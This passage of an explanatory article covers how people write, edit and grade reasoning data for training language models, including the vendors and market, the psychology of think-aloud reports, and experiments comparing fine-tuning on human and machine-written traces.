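# Human-generated reasoning data for training AI models: how it is made, how it is checked, and how its makers are treated

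## What is human-generated reasoning data, and who is involved in making it?

Human-generated reasoning data is material that people write, correct or grade to teach AI models to work through problems in steps. Mathematicians, doctors, lawyers and programmers produce much of it, usually as freelancers. Companies recruit them and sell their work to the developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The data includes written solutions, but also a physician's list of the points that a good answer about chest pain must contain, or a mock accounting office that an engineer builds for a model to practise in.

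The basic object is the reasoning trace, a written record of the steps by which a person or a model gets from a problem to an answer. Researchers also call it a chain of thought. Take a problem for a ten-year-old: Mira buys 3 packs of 12 pencils, gives a quarter of the pencils to her brother and then loses 2. How many does she have left? A trace might run:

1. 3 packs of 12 pencils make 3 × 12 = 36 pencils.
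2. A quarter of 36 is 36 ÷ 4 = 9, so her brother gets 9.
3. That leaves 36 − 9 = 27.
4. She loses 2, so 27 − 2 = 25 remain.

Most adults would do some of this without noticing. So even here, a person writes the trace for a reader, and it may not match what the writer was thinking.

### How models learn from it

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Developers first build its general ability by training it on enormous amounts of existing text. They mostly use reasoning data afterwards, in a stage called post-training, through three methods that each use it differently.

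Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs complete traces because the developer adjusts the model to make each token of a trace more probable, given the problem and the tokens before it. The model learns to produce similar traces, including the habits and mistakes of whoever wrote them.

Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no written steps. The model makes its own attempts, often many at the same problem, a grader scores them, and training makes the kind of attempt that scored well more likely. People supply the problem and some way of scoring. For the pencils, a short program can check whether an attempt ends in 25. An attempt that reaches 25 through two errors that cancel out will also pass, which is one reason researchers became interested in judging steps as well as answers. An older variant, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), gets its scores from a second model trained on people's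 choices between pairs of responses, known as preference data.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It often takes the form of SFT on machine-written traces. In 2025, for example, the Chinese developer DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller models on about 800,000 examples it had prepared with its reasoning model R1. Distillation can pass on what people contributed to the stronger model without anyone hiring them again.

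### What people contribute

The pencil problem illustrates most forms of human work. A tutor who writes the four lines from scratch supplies a full trace. If a model's solution gives a quarter of 36 as 12, the tutor can edit the model's trace by correcting line 2 and everything that follows from it. In roughly the same way, DeepSeek had annotators clean up traces from an early model, then used the cleaned traces to start training R1.

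Alternatively, the tutor can mark each line right or wrong without changing the text. These marks are step labels, which judge individual steps rather than the final answer. A developer can use them to train a process reward model (PRM), which then scores the steps of new solutions automatically. The tutor can also provide only the problem and the checked answer, 25, and let the model write the steps.

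Many professional tasks have no single right answer, so an expert writes a rubric, a list of separately checkable criteria, often with weights. A rubric for a legal memo might award five points for stating the deadline for an appeal and deduct three for relying on a repealed statute. A second model can then check each answer against the rubric and give partial credit. Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm, describes a 2025 test of professional work in which about 100 experts helped develop 200 cases, with an average of 29 criteria each.

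The most elaborate contribution is an RL environment, which is a task with the tools, files and automatic grader a model needs to practise it. In an example from Contrary Research, an environment for a customer service agent would need a realistic help desk with tickets, customer histories, reference articles and rules for passing a case to a superior, plus a grader that scores accuracy, response time and compliance with company policy.

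A full trace gives the model one solution to imitate. With a problem that has a checked answer, a rubric or an environment, the model can make as many attempts as the developer will pay to run, so an hour of an expert's time can support much more training.

### From school problems to simulated offices

In 2021 OpenAI published GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school word problems with solutions that people had written in ordinary sentences. It collected the first thousand from freelancers hired through Upwork, a general marketplace, and the rest through Surge AI, a labelling company. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind used GSM8K to compare feedback on the steps of a solution with feedback on the final answer. In 2023 OpenAI released PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 labels on individual steps in a model's solutions to competition mathematics problems.

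In September 2024, the method changed with OpenAI's o1, which the company trained with RL to produce a long chain of thought before answering. In January 2025, DeepSeek described its own method and an experimental model, R1-Zero, which it trained with RL on problems that could be checked automatically, without first fine-tuning it on example traces.

The market for human reasoning grew very fast despite this. micro1, a recruiting start-up that moved into training data, went from $7 million in annualized revenue at the start of 2025 to $100 million in December, according to Contrary Research. *Feeding the machine*, a Verge article from the same month, attributes most recent improvements in models to training techniques that use smaller datasets, tailor-made by experts in fields such as programming and finance. This does not show whether hand-written traces still help, since much of what experts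 now sell is problems and marking schemes.

The same shift has reached China, about half a year after Silicon Valley, according to 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on the industry. Buyers there used to want labels and now want tasks, environments and verifiers (programs that check a model's work). According to the report, sellers quote 1,000 to 3,000 yuan for one record of a user's behaviour in an application, and around 10,000 yuan for a workplace task with every operation recorded.

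Ordinary company records are a newer source of training data. In October 2026, micro1 committed to spending $1 billion within 12 months on company data for training AI agents, with financing from Citi and Hercules (Constantin, 2026, *micro1 commits $1bn to company data for AI agents, financed by Citi*). The Paris start-up Ooak also licenses corporate data, and it builds simulated environments out of office work. It says its annualized revenue has passed $100 million (Shao, 2026, *Startup Ooak says it tops $100m in annualized revenue*). People generated this material too, but in the course of their jobs rather than to train a model.

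### The chain from developer to worker

A typical order starts when a developer wants its model to improve at something, such as tax law or debugging. The Information, a technology news site, reports that individual teams or even individual researchers often make their own deals with data companies. Anthropic has tried many such companies, while OpenAI manages its relationships with them through a central data team.

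Vendors are companies that recruit data workers (anyone paid to produce, label or check training data) and sell their output to developers. Workers usually deal with the vendor's platform, the website where they apply, find tasks and log their hours. Sometimes the platform has a different name from the vendor, as with Scale AI's Outlier and Surge AI's DataAnnotation. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes these platforms as labor middlemen and says their recruits include professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, full-time employees with a side job and recent holders of advanced degrees who cannot find other work.

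Mercor, one of the largest vendors, recruits expert annotators (data workers hired for professional or academic knowledge) through a 20-minute video interview, according to Contrary Research. An AI voice agent goes through the applicant's résumé and asks follow-up questions. Applicants can retake the interview up to three times. Before starting, those whom Mercor selects for a project go through identity and background checks and sign terms of work and an agreement on confidentiality and intellectual property. One pass can count for several projects, so a physician who has shown skill in diagnosis does not have to requalify each time.

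The main vendors started out differently, but their products have become more similar. The table uses Contrary Research's profiles from early 2026, plus newer revenue figures for Mercor and Handshake. The Information got Mercor's figure from financial documents and Handshake's from two people who described the company's finances.

| Vendor and founding year | Original business | What it offers AI developers | Latest revenue figure |
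|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor, 2023 | Matching engineers with employers | Experts who rank answers, write example answers and rubrics, and build RL environments | $614 million gross in the first half of 2026 |
| Surge AI, 2020 | Training data | Example answers, preference data, rubrics, evaluations, RL environments | $1.2 billion in 2024 |
| Scale AI, 2016 | Data labelling | Human annotation, synthetic data, model evaluation | About $870 million in 2024 |
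| Turing, 2018 | Placing software developers | Data for code generation, RL environments, training for agents beyond coding | About $300 million annualized, undated |
| Handshake AI, 2014 (parent company) | Job site for students | Students and graduates with subject knowledge, and quality checks on their work | Nearly $1 billion annualized in 2026 |
| micro1, 2022 | Recruiting with an AI interviewer | Experts for preference data and evaluation, and now company data | $100 million annualized in December 2025 |

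Vendors can lose customers quickly. OpenAI and Google ended their work with Scale AI because Meta, a direct competitor, bought 49% of the company in June 2025. Mercor, Surge and others picked up the business. Vendors still depend on a few buyers, and about 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026), Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, says the company's next step is to also sell evaluations and training to ordinary businesses. The post announced a funding round that valued Mercor at $20 billion.

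### How large the trade is

*Feeding the machine* acknowledges that nobody has good statistics on spending, but reports rough estimates from investors and insiders of more than $10 billion in 2025, the vast majority of it from about five companies. Slator's *An Inside Look at the USD 9 Billion Market* estimates about $9.3 billion for 2026, including data and services for every stage from training to deployment. Slator's estimate is lower even though it is for a later year, perhaps partly because it counts only what companies buy from outside suppliers.

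Vendors' revenue offers a partial check. Mercor's revenue was running at $2 billion a year by June 2026, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. Adding Handshake's current annual rate and Surge's 2024 sales brings the total for the three companies to a little over $4 billion. Around $10 billion is therefore believable for the whole industry, but Slator's forecast of 18% annual growth looks low given that Mercor's half-year revenue was 70% above its total for the previous year. None of these figures separates reasoning data from other kinds of data.

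The size of the workforce is harder to estimate, because vendors prefer to advertise the size of their networks. Scale AI claims more than 700,000 people with degrees, Contrary Research credits Surge with about a million annotators and Turing with over three million developers, and Foody writes of "more than five million experts in our network getting paid" to train models. According to 茄子, about two-thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to contractors, or some $410 million for the first half of 2026. Spread over five million people, that is roughly $80 each for six months, on projects where an hour of expert time can cost more than that, so Foody's figure cannot describe regular work. Mercor has elsewhere said that around 30,000 professionals work on its platform in a week, which is a far better guide to how many people are working at any one time. The networks surely overlap as well, since a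 lawyer can sign up with four vendors.

### What developers disclose

The early datasets were fairly well documented. OpenAI released GSM8K and PRM800K publicly and named the company that helped collect GSM8K. Developers now disclose much less about their data.

*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) used ten questions to review the public documents on six model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The questions included who chose the goals of training, how the developer hired and prepared annotators, how much data it collected and whether it published any. Developers mostly explained what form the annotation took and how they used the results in training. They gave little detail on how they selected and trained annotators or how the annotators' backgrounds might affect the data, and they did not properly document how they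 chose prompts or filtered the resulting data. Chalkidis found recent documents particularly opaque about how developers collected human feedback and was concerned that this hides the labor involved. The survey leaves out Mistral, a French developer, because its documents barely discuss the subject.

The survey covers preference data, and its newest documents date from August 2025, so it is only indirect evidence about traces, rubrics and environments. There is little reason to think developers are more open about those, which are newer and more commercially sensitive. A reader of a typical model report cannot tell how many people worked on the reasoning data, which vendors employed them, what instructions they followed or what share of the traces a person wrote.

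Most of what outsiders know about the supply chain has come from vendors and workers. The list of Mercor's top customers, which includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, became public because the company had given it to potential investors. Vendors also publish their own figures, but they do this to attract customers, recruits and capital. Workers know the tasks and instructions first-hand, but their confidentiality agreements limit how much they can describe.

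## How is an expert's thinking turned into a written trace?

Mathematicians usually write up a solution after they have found it. They put the steps in the order that is easiest to follow and leave out failed attempts, because a reader who only wants to know whether the answer is right doesn't need them. A model trained on such solutions therefore gets very few examples of how to look for an answer.

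Take this problem: what is the smallest positive whole number n for which n² + n + 41 is not prime? A polished trace might run:

1. Write the expression as n(n + 1) + 41.
2. For n = 40 it equals 40 × 41 + 41 = 41² = 1681, which is not prime.
3. For n = 1 to 39 the values run from 43 to 1601, and a table of primes contains all of them.
4. The answer is 40.

Every line is correct, but nothing explains why anyone would try 40. An exploratory trace of the same problem might run:

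> I'll try small numbers first. n = 1 to 5 gives 43, 47, 53, 61 and 71, and n = 10 gives 151. These are all prime, so maybe the expression is always prime and the question is a trick. Can I prove that? n(n + 1) is always even, so adding 41 gives an odd number and 2 never divides it. For 3, n(n + 1) leaves remainder 0 or 2, and 41 leaves 2, so the total leaves 2 or 1, never 0. The same check rules out 5 and 7. This looks promising, but I can't go through every prime like this, and 41 looks dangerous. If n = 41, then 41 divides all three terms, so my guess was wrong. Is 41 the smallest? 41 divides the total whenever it divides n or n + 1, so n = 40 works too and gives 41². Below 40, the total is less than 41², so if it isn't prime it has a prime factor below 41. I've already ruled out 2, 3, 5 and 7, and the same check rules out 11, 13, 17, 19, 23, 29, 31 and 37. So the answer is 40.

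The wrong guess is worth keeping here because trying to prove it led the solver to the divisibility check that later finishes the problem. The trace also records why the solver gave up the guess. But someone who knew the answer from the start could have written the second trace too, so an exploratory style doesn't prove that a trace records real thinking. Whether it does depends on how people produce the trace, and psychologists have argued for decades about when such accounts are accurate.

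### What people can report

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed experiments in which people explained their own behaviour, and concluded that people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and solutions. When asked for a cause, people offer one that seems plausible, and sometimes it happens to be the real one.

One of their examples is an experiment that the psychologist Norman Maier published in 1931. Two cords hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other, and the subject had to tie them together. Most people could not find the hardest solution unaided, which was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. After several minutes Maier would casually set a cord swinging, and subjects typically found the solution within 45 seconds. When asked where the idea came from, people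 said things like "It just dawned on me." A psychology professor described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Slightly less than a third mentioned Maier's hint, even under persistent questioning. Some subjects had first seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them said that it had helped and the real hint had not.

Mathematicians give similar accounts. Nisbett and Wilson cite Henri Poincaré, who recalled that a key idea about a class of functions came to him as he stepped onto an omnibus. Nothing in his earlier thoughts seemed to him to have led up to it, so he could write down the idea but not the steps that produced it.

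Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, answered that the inaccurate reports came from asking for information people had never attended to. They proposed that people can put into words whatever is in short-term memory, the small store that holds what they are attending to at the moment. How much speaking disturbs the thinking then depends on what the instructions ask for:

- **Thoughts already in words (level 1).** Saying them aloud neither changes nor slows the thinking.
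- **Thoughts in another form, such as a mental picture (level 2).** Translating them into words takes time, but the thinking follows the same course.
- **Explanations, reasons or only certain kinds of thought (level 3).** People have to produce or select something extra, and this can change how they think.

In a 1962 experiment that Ericsson and Simon discuss, people solved versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between pegs. Those who had to give a reason for every move solved the practice puzzles in fewer moves and did much better on a harder one afterwards. A psychologist would see this effect as a distortion, but a developer may well prefer it, since training data should contain good reasoning, which is not necessarily typical reasoning.

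Another limit matters more for experts: as people practise a task, its intermediate steps stop passing through short-term memory, and they can no longer report them. An adult who adds 3 and 4 retrieves 7 from memory and has no intermediate step to report. Multiplying 17 by 45 usually still involves steps the person can report, such as the partial product 315. In one study of mental multiplication, two of the faster subjects came to say only the initial problem and the intermediate results, and said that fuller reporting interfered with their recall. By the same logic, a doctor who recognises a rash at a glance can name the disease, but a list of the features that led to the diagnosis will be partly a reconstruction.

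The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Nisbett and Wilson mostly studied how people answered questions about causes after the fact. Ericsson and Simon mainly defended reports of what people think during a task. On either account, an annotator's answer to "what are you thinking?" is more trustworthy than their answer to "why did you do that?"

### During the task or afterwards

Psychologists distinguish concurrent reports, given while working, from retrospective ones, given afterwards from memory. Concurrent reports have the better record. *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants in total, that compared people who spoke while working with people who worked silently. Thinking aloud had no detectable effect on performance (a correlation of −0.03), but describing or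 explaining one's thoughts improved performance. All the methods tended to slow people down.

An average near zero can hide effects that differ between tasks. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, tested 24 students on four tasks and found that thinking aloud changed accuracy on two of them. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when students chose the better of two gambles, and fell by 14 points when they added three three-digit numbers in their heads. The drop in addition fits Ericsson and Simon's theory, because holding partial sums already fills short-term memory, but the theory did not predict the improvement with gambles. Each figure comes from only six students per condition, so the size of these effects is uncertain. The study also found that students who solved a problem silently and described their thoughts immediately afterwards forgot or invented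 a substantial amount in all four tasks.

Speaking while working is difficult, though, when a task is mentally demanding or involves listening, as Van Gog, Brand-Gruwel and colleagues (2008) point out in *Uncovering cognitive processes*. They describe a compromise in which people work silently, then recall what they were thinking while watching a replay of their mouse, keyboard and eye movements. *Uncovering video-based learning processes* (2026) compared the three approaches with people learning from videos, and recall with a replay of their gaze produced the most information. The extra information is not necessarily accurate, but a replay gives people something to check their memory against. A screen recording could do the same for a programmer or an accountant.

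### Typed solutions

In the simplest method, an annotator solves a problem, types out the steps and submits them with the answer. This requires no special equipment and no time beyond solving the problem and writing it up. The GSM8K solutions were written this way. The result is a retrospective report, which omits false starts that the annotator has forgotten or edited out for the reader. It is also hard to tell from a typed solution whether the annotator used a chatbot.

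DeepSeek gives the omissions as a reason for training R1-Zero without example traces. Its researchers write in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) that human responses often leave out reflection and verification, and that imitating them may keep a model from finding better strategies. Nvidia has compared four versions of human-written solutions to test how much the form of a solution matters.

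Training on finished solutions may make a model worse at imitating how a novice thinks. Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, took 630 remarks that ten students had made while solving chemistry problems and asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to supply the next remark as a novice would. Where a student had said only "Two atoms", the model wrote a plan for the whole problem. Its remarks were longer than the students' and followed more smoothly from what came before, and giving it more context made this worse. The researchers suspect that training on polished expert solutions is the cause, but they did not test this. They also point out that a model has none of the memory limits that make people break off mid-thought.

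### Recorded speech

The think-aloud method records thoughts before anyone can tidy them, but it used to be too laborious to use with more than a handful of participants. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) automated most of the work in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*. They recruited 700 people online to play the Game of 24, in which players add, subtract, multiply or divide four numbers to make 24. They asked 640 of them to say everything that went through their minds, and the other 60 played without that instruction.

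Each participant did two practice problems and then ten real ones, with up to three minutes for each. Every 20 seconds, software checked the sound level and prompted anyone who had gone too quiet. After each problem, participants rated how fully they had spoken, and those who gave low ratings were reminded to say more. A speech-recognition model transcribed the recordings. A language model then converted each transcript into a diagram of the search, showing which numbers the participant had available at each point and which operations they tried next.

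Even with this prompting, 1,240 of the 6,400 recordings contained nothing relevant to the task. After further exclusions, 4,947 recordings from 541 people remained. Participants who thought aloud solved 49% of the problems, while the control group solved 53% of the same problems, a difference just short of statistical significance. Those who thought aloud also took longer, averaging 125 seconds against 118. The same problems were hard for both groups, so there was no sign that speaking changed how people approached them, although a control group of 60 may be too small to detect a modest effect.

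Players solved only 20% of the problems that require division, compared with 59% of the rest. The recordings showed that 47% of the people who failed a problem requiring division had never tried dividing, something their answers alone could not reveal.

Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, found something similar with 72 people choosing between risky options. They had a language model write small programs to predict each person's choices, either from earlier choices alone or from those choices plus the person's spoken thoughts. Adding the speech improved predictions on average and led to a different kind of program for 69% of participants. For about 40% of participants, however, the programs based on choices alone did at least as well.

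Analysing the recordings by hand takes much longer than making them. Two of the researchers in the Game of 24 study coded 50 recordings by hand to check the software. This took them an average of 8 hours and 15 minutes, or about ten minutes for each attempt of roughly two minutes. At that rate, the full set would have taken 816 hours. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet coded the full set in under two hours for $74, although it agreed with the human coders less well than they agreed with each other. Participants were paid a base rate of $6.35 for a session with a median length of 34 minutes, and a specialist would cost far more.

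Wurgaft and colleagues were studying people, not preparing training data. A developer who wanted to train a model on such recordings would have another problem, because much of what people say is too fragmentary to follow. Someone would have to fill in the gaps, and the more they filled in, the more the result would resemble a written solution.

### Instructions that ask for wrong turns

Another option is to keep the typing and ask for the missing parts. In autumn 2024 a team led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University tried to reproduce the abilities of OpenAI's o1. Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *O1 Replication Journey*, called their approach "journey learning": training a model on the whole search for an answer, including mistakes and backtracking, instead of only on the correct path. They designed a procedure for producing such traces from people's notes:

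1. An annotator writes a solution of several lines to a competition mathematics problem. It need not include every passing thought, but it must record each attempt, reflection, association and correction, with the reason for each change of direction.
2. The annotator spells out what a human reader would take for granted, such as which earlier formula a line relies on, because a model may fill the gap with something false.
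3. A language model expands the notes to thousands of tokens. Its instructions are to split the work into smaller steps, add pauses for reflection and write as if solving the problem for the first time.

For the problem about n² + n + 41, the annotator might write: "Guessed always prime. Tried to prove it by ruling out small factors. n = 41 breaks it, and then so does 40." The model would then write the rest of the trace.

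This saves the expert a great deal of typing, though the researchers' description doesn't include the time per problem. But much of the finished trace is invented. The model adds the pauses and the tone of discovery, even though it already has the solution. In *What would be an effective annotation strategy for human-ai collaboration?*, a short summary of the method, the research group GAIR also asks annotators to capture changes of thought that they did not consciously recognise. If Ericsson and Simon are right, annotators can only guess at those changes.

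In the project's best-known result, journey learning beat training on correct paths alone by about 8 percentage points on 500 mathematics problems. This does not test the procedure, because humans did not write the 327 traces behind the gain. Software assembled them from a branching set of steps that a model had generated, and GPT-4o smoothed them into prose. In a separate attempt, experts documented their full thought process, but this produced only a small amount of data. A month later, the group's second report, by Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024), also titled *O1 Replication Journey*, still listed complete human annotation as a way to get authentic traces. But the researchers chose distillation from o1, which they described as cost-effective and reliable. They did not publish a cost comparison.

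### Editing a model's trace

DeepSeek went further and left the reasoning itself to a model. The traces that its annotators cleaned up for R1 came from R1-Zero, which could solve hard problems but wrote traces that were difficult to read and sometimes switched between languages. The supplement to the R1 paper describes the procedure:

1. Researchers collected thousands of varied reasoning problems and had R1-Zero generate several traces for each.
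2. They kept only traces with a correct final answer and a readable format, using software to compare mathematical answers and rules to filter out repetition and mixed languages.
3. Human annotators rewrote traces in a more natural, conversational style.
4. A language model received these rewrites as examples and rewrote further traces in the same style.
5. People checked all of the model's rewrites for quality and consistency.

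DeepSeek also used its general model, V3, to tidy the wording, write a readable summary of each solution and translate the reasoning into the language of the question.

This method produces more traces for the same human effort than the others do, because annotators only have to write enough examples to set the style. The checking in the last step is harder to reduce. DeepSeek does not report how many annotators it used, how many traces they rewrote or how long this took. As a rough guide, mathematics examples in R1's later fine-tuning set average about 6,100 tokens, or perhaps 4,500 words of English, so reading one closely could take twenty minutes, before any correction. The starting traces may have been shorter.

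In this procedure, the model searches for the answer, while annotators shape the voice of the written reasoning and check it. DeepSeek says it wanted this voice mainly to improve the product, since users find a response more engaging when the reasoning sounds like a person thinking in the first person. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often writes "I". The researchers warn that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and say that it mostly reflects DeepSeek's engineering choices, not human-like intelligence.

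Rewriting can also remove useful reasoning. The same researchers acknowledge that R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have potential beyond the methods people would think of. An annotator who finds an unfamiliar step has to decide whether it is a mistake or a valid method they don't know, which can be very hard in a long trace that ends in the right answer.

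## Do models reason better after training on human-written traces?

In most published experiments, models trained directly on people's solutions do worse than models trained on another model's solutions. In one experiment, they did worse than with no further training. Human solutions are more useful when a model rewrites them first, or when the task follows a fixed professional procedure.

### The loss in supervised fine-tuning

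SFT adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce a quantity called the loss. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, give the standard formula:

L(θ, D) = −E [ Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ]

- θ stands for the model's parameters.
- D is the dataset. Each example in it pairs a problem x with a trace y.
- yₜ is the token at position t in the trace, and y₁ … yₜ₋₁ are the tokens before it.
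- p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) is the probability the model gives to that token, given the problem and the trace so far.
- log is the natural logarithm, Σₜ adds up the results for all tokens in the trace, and E averages over the dataset.

The logarithm of a probability is zero or negative, so the minus sign makes the loss zero if the model gives every token in the trace a probability of 1, and positive otherwise. A token with probability 0.98 adds 0.02 to the loss, while a token with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. Surprising tokens therefore dominate the loss, whether they express a clever idea or just an unusual turn of phrase, and the formula doesn't measure whether a step is true.

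Human text is "out of distribution" for a model if the model would rarely write it, so that many of its tokens get low probabilities. Even ordinary English can be out of distribution. The polished solution for n² + n + 41 turns to n = 40 in its second line, and nothing before that leads to 40. The number is probably hard for a model to predict there, but SFT trains the model to produce it anyway, without a reason. In the exploratory version, 40 comes after the solver notices that 41 fails, which makes it much easier to predict. *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (Mendes, Park and Ritter, 2026) calls gaps like the one in the polished solution "didactic shortcuts", steps that experts leave out because a human reader can fill them in.

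### Fifty problems, four human versions

Nvidia's researchers tried to remove these gaps. For *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) asked volunteers to solve 50 problems from an online mathematics forum, roughly at the level of American high-school competitions up to the national olympiad. The volunteers were former competitors who had become students, professors and engineers. Their solutions went through four versions:

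1. The solvers documented their thinking in great detail, with instructions not to copy the style of reasoning models such as R1.
2. They divided each solution into marked phases, such as restating the problem, trying a straightforward approach, running into an obstacle ("But wait...") and trying something else.
3. They added a phase for special cases and simpler versions of the problem, a technique they use with human students.
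4. They put the steps in the order in which someone might discover them. A solver who finds that angles A and B are equal, and then that B and C are equal, should only then conclude that the triangle is equilateral.

The researchers fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, a base model that has not been through post-training, on each version separately. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the base model on 50 traces for the same problems by QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from the Qwen family. They had QwQ generate 512 solutions per problem and kept one that reached the correct answer.

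The test consisted of 256 competition problems from 2024 and 2025, with 64 attempts at each. Single-attempt accuracy is the share of all attempts that were correct. Majority voting counts a problem as solved if the most frequent of the 64 answers is correct. For comparison, the researchers also tested Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a much larger mathematics model that does not write long exploratory traces.

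| Model and training data | Average trace length (tokens) | Single attempts | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, human version 1 | 2,679 | 5.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, human version 2 | 2,840 | 5.0% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, human version 3 | 3,088 | 3.9% | 10.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, human version 4 | 3,171 | 4.5% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, version 4 after editing by a model with instructions | 2,591 | 7.8% | 18.0% |
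| Qwen2.5-32B, version 4 after editing by a model with instructions and example traces | 1,367 | 10.0% | 15.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, QwQ traces | 3,444 | 19.3% | 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, no further training | none | 11.7% | 16.1% |

The differences between the four human versions could be due to chance, but the gap between them and the QwQ traces is too large for that. Training on only 20 QwQ traces still gave 17.1%. The human results compare better under majority voting, where version 1 nearly matches the larger model. So after training on human solutions, the model could find the right answer to a fair number of problems, but not reliably.

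These figures don't establish that training on the human solutions made the model worse. The closest result to an untrained baseline comes from the same base model with 20 QwQ traces in its prompt. It scored 5.4%, about the same as after training on human versions 1 and 2.

Length, correctness, stock phrases and problem variety do not explain the difference in results. The human solutions were somewhat shorter, but QwQ traces averaging only 2,421 tokens still gave 19.7%. Fifty QwQ traces with wrong answers gave 21.2%. Removing the ten most common phrases like "but wait" from the QwQ traces had little effect (18.7%). Five solutions to each of ten problems worked as well as one solution to each of fifty.

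Du and colleagues suspect that the volunteers' differing styles made it hard for the model to learn a stable pattern from so few examples. The gain from editing fits this explanation, since having one model edit all the solutions would make them more uniform. But editing also shortened them, by more than half in one case, so uniformity may not be the only cause of the gain. Training on fifty solutions by a single author would test the explanation better.

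### Traces with wrong answers

Chandra and colleagues compared training on human solutions with training on machine-written traces. They had Gemma-2-27B-IT, a Google model, generate 64 solutions for each training problem, then sorted these by whether the final answer was right. They fine-tuned smaller models on the human solutions, the traces with right answers or the traces with wrong answers. They also fine-tuned models on human solutions that Gemma had paraphrased, with instructions to keep them correct and add no new detail.

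The tests were GSM8K; MATH, a set of competition problems; and MBPP, a set of short Python programming tasks. The table gives the best accuracy each model reached during training.

| Test and model | Human solutions | Machine traces, right answers | Machine traces, wrong answers | Paraphrased human solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Gemma 2B | 29% | 38% | 40% | not reported |
| GSM8K, Llama 8B | 39% | 58% | 59% | not reported |
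| MATH, Gemma 2B | 17% | 23% | 19% | 20% |
| MATH, Gemma 9B | 30% | 34% | 32% | 37% |
| MBPP, Gemma 2B | 22% | 29% | 26% | 28% |
| MBPP, Llama 8B | 40% | 49% | 43% | 45% |
| MBPP, Qwen 1.5B | 28% | 47% | 45% | 46% |

Training on human solutions gave the lowest score in every row. It still helped Gemma 2B, which solved only 12% of the MATH problems before any fine-tuning. But the model also reached 17% without fine-tuning when the researchers put four worked examples in its prompt.

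Wrong-answer traces can help because much of their content is right. The researchers read ten of the 27B model's wrong-answer traces and found only minor problems in six. Of ten right-answer traces, four were fundamentally flawed. In one of these, the model had to count the ways a student can choose four courses from a list of six, including English and at least one of algebra and geometry. It correctly found three programmes with both mathematics courses, but then counted them again as "English, algebra and another math course", and a third time with geometry in place of algebra. The sum, 3 + 3 + 3, happens to equal the correct total of 9.

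Chandra and colleagues point to the loss at the start of training to explain why the human solutions did worse. On MATH, Gemma 2B's starting loss was 0.86 for human solutions, 0.57 for machine traces with right answers and 0.58 for machine traces with wrong answers. If these are averages per token, as is usual, the model gave a typical token a probability of about 42% in the human text and 57% in the machine text.

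However, a low starting loss is not enough. The researchers also had the 27B model write thoroughly flawed traces with made-up formulas and false lemmas. Gemma 2B's starting loss on these was just as low, at 0.59, but after training on them alone it solved only 8% of the MATH problems. After training on a mix of one flawed trace to every three right-answer traces, it solved 18%, still slightly above its score after training on human solutions. Correctness also mattered on Countdown, a number puzzle similar to the Game of 24. Three small models scored 34–38% on it after training on right-answer traces and 16–21% after training on wrong-answer ones. Countdown has no human solutions for comparison.

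The paraphrasing test is the best evidence that form matters, because the mathematics stayed the same. For Gemma 9B, rewording the human solutions raised accuracy from 30% to 37%, a larger gain than replacing them with the 27B model's own. But rewording made the text only slightly more predictable. Perplexity (e raised to the average loss per token) fell from 3.996 to 3.873, which is a drop in loss of about 0.03. The gap in loss between human and machine text at the start of training was 0.29. The two measurements may not be strictly comparable, but rewording probably also helps in some other way, perhaps by making the solutions more consistent or spelling out their logic.

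*Hint Tuning* (2026) found that models learned more from their own traces than from those of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. This fits the distribution explanation better. The paper suggests that R1 differs from these models in notation, level of abstraction and step size, so they have to adapt to a new style as well as improve.

### Traces that readers find hard to follow

Experts who write for other people try to be clear, and Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, tested whether traces that are clear to readers are also better for training models. They fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, to answer questions about which events in a passage happened at the same time. They used four kinds of trace: R1's traces, summaries of those traces, explanations that a model wrote afterwards,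 and short traces that a program assembled from the relevant facts.

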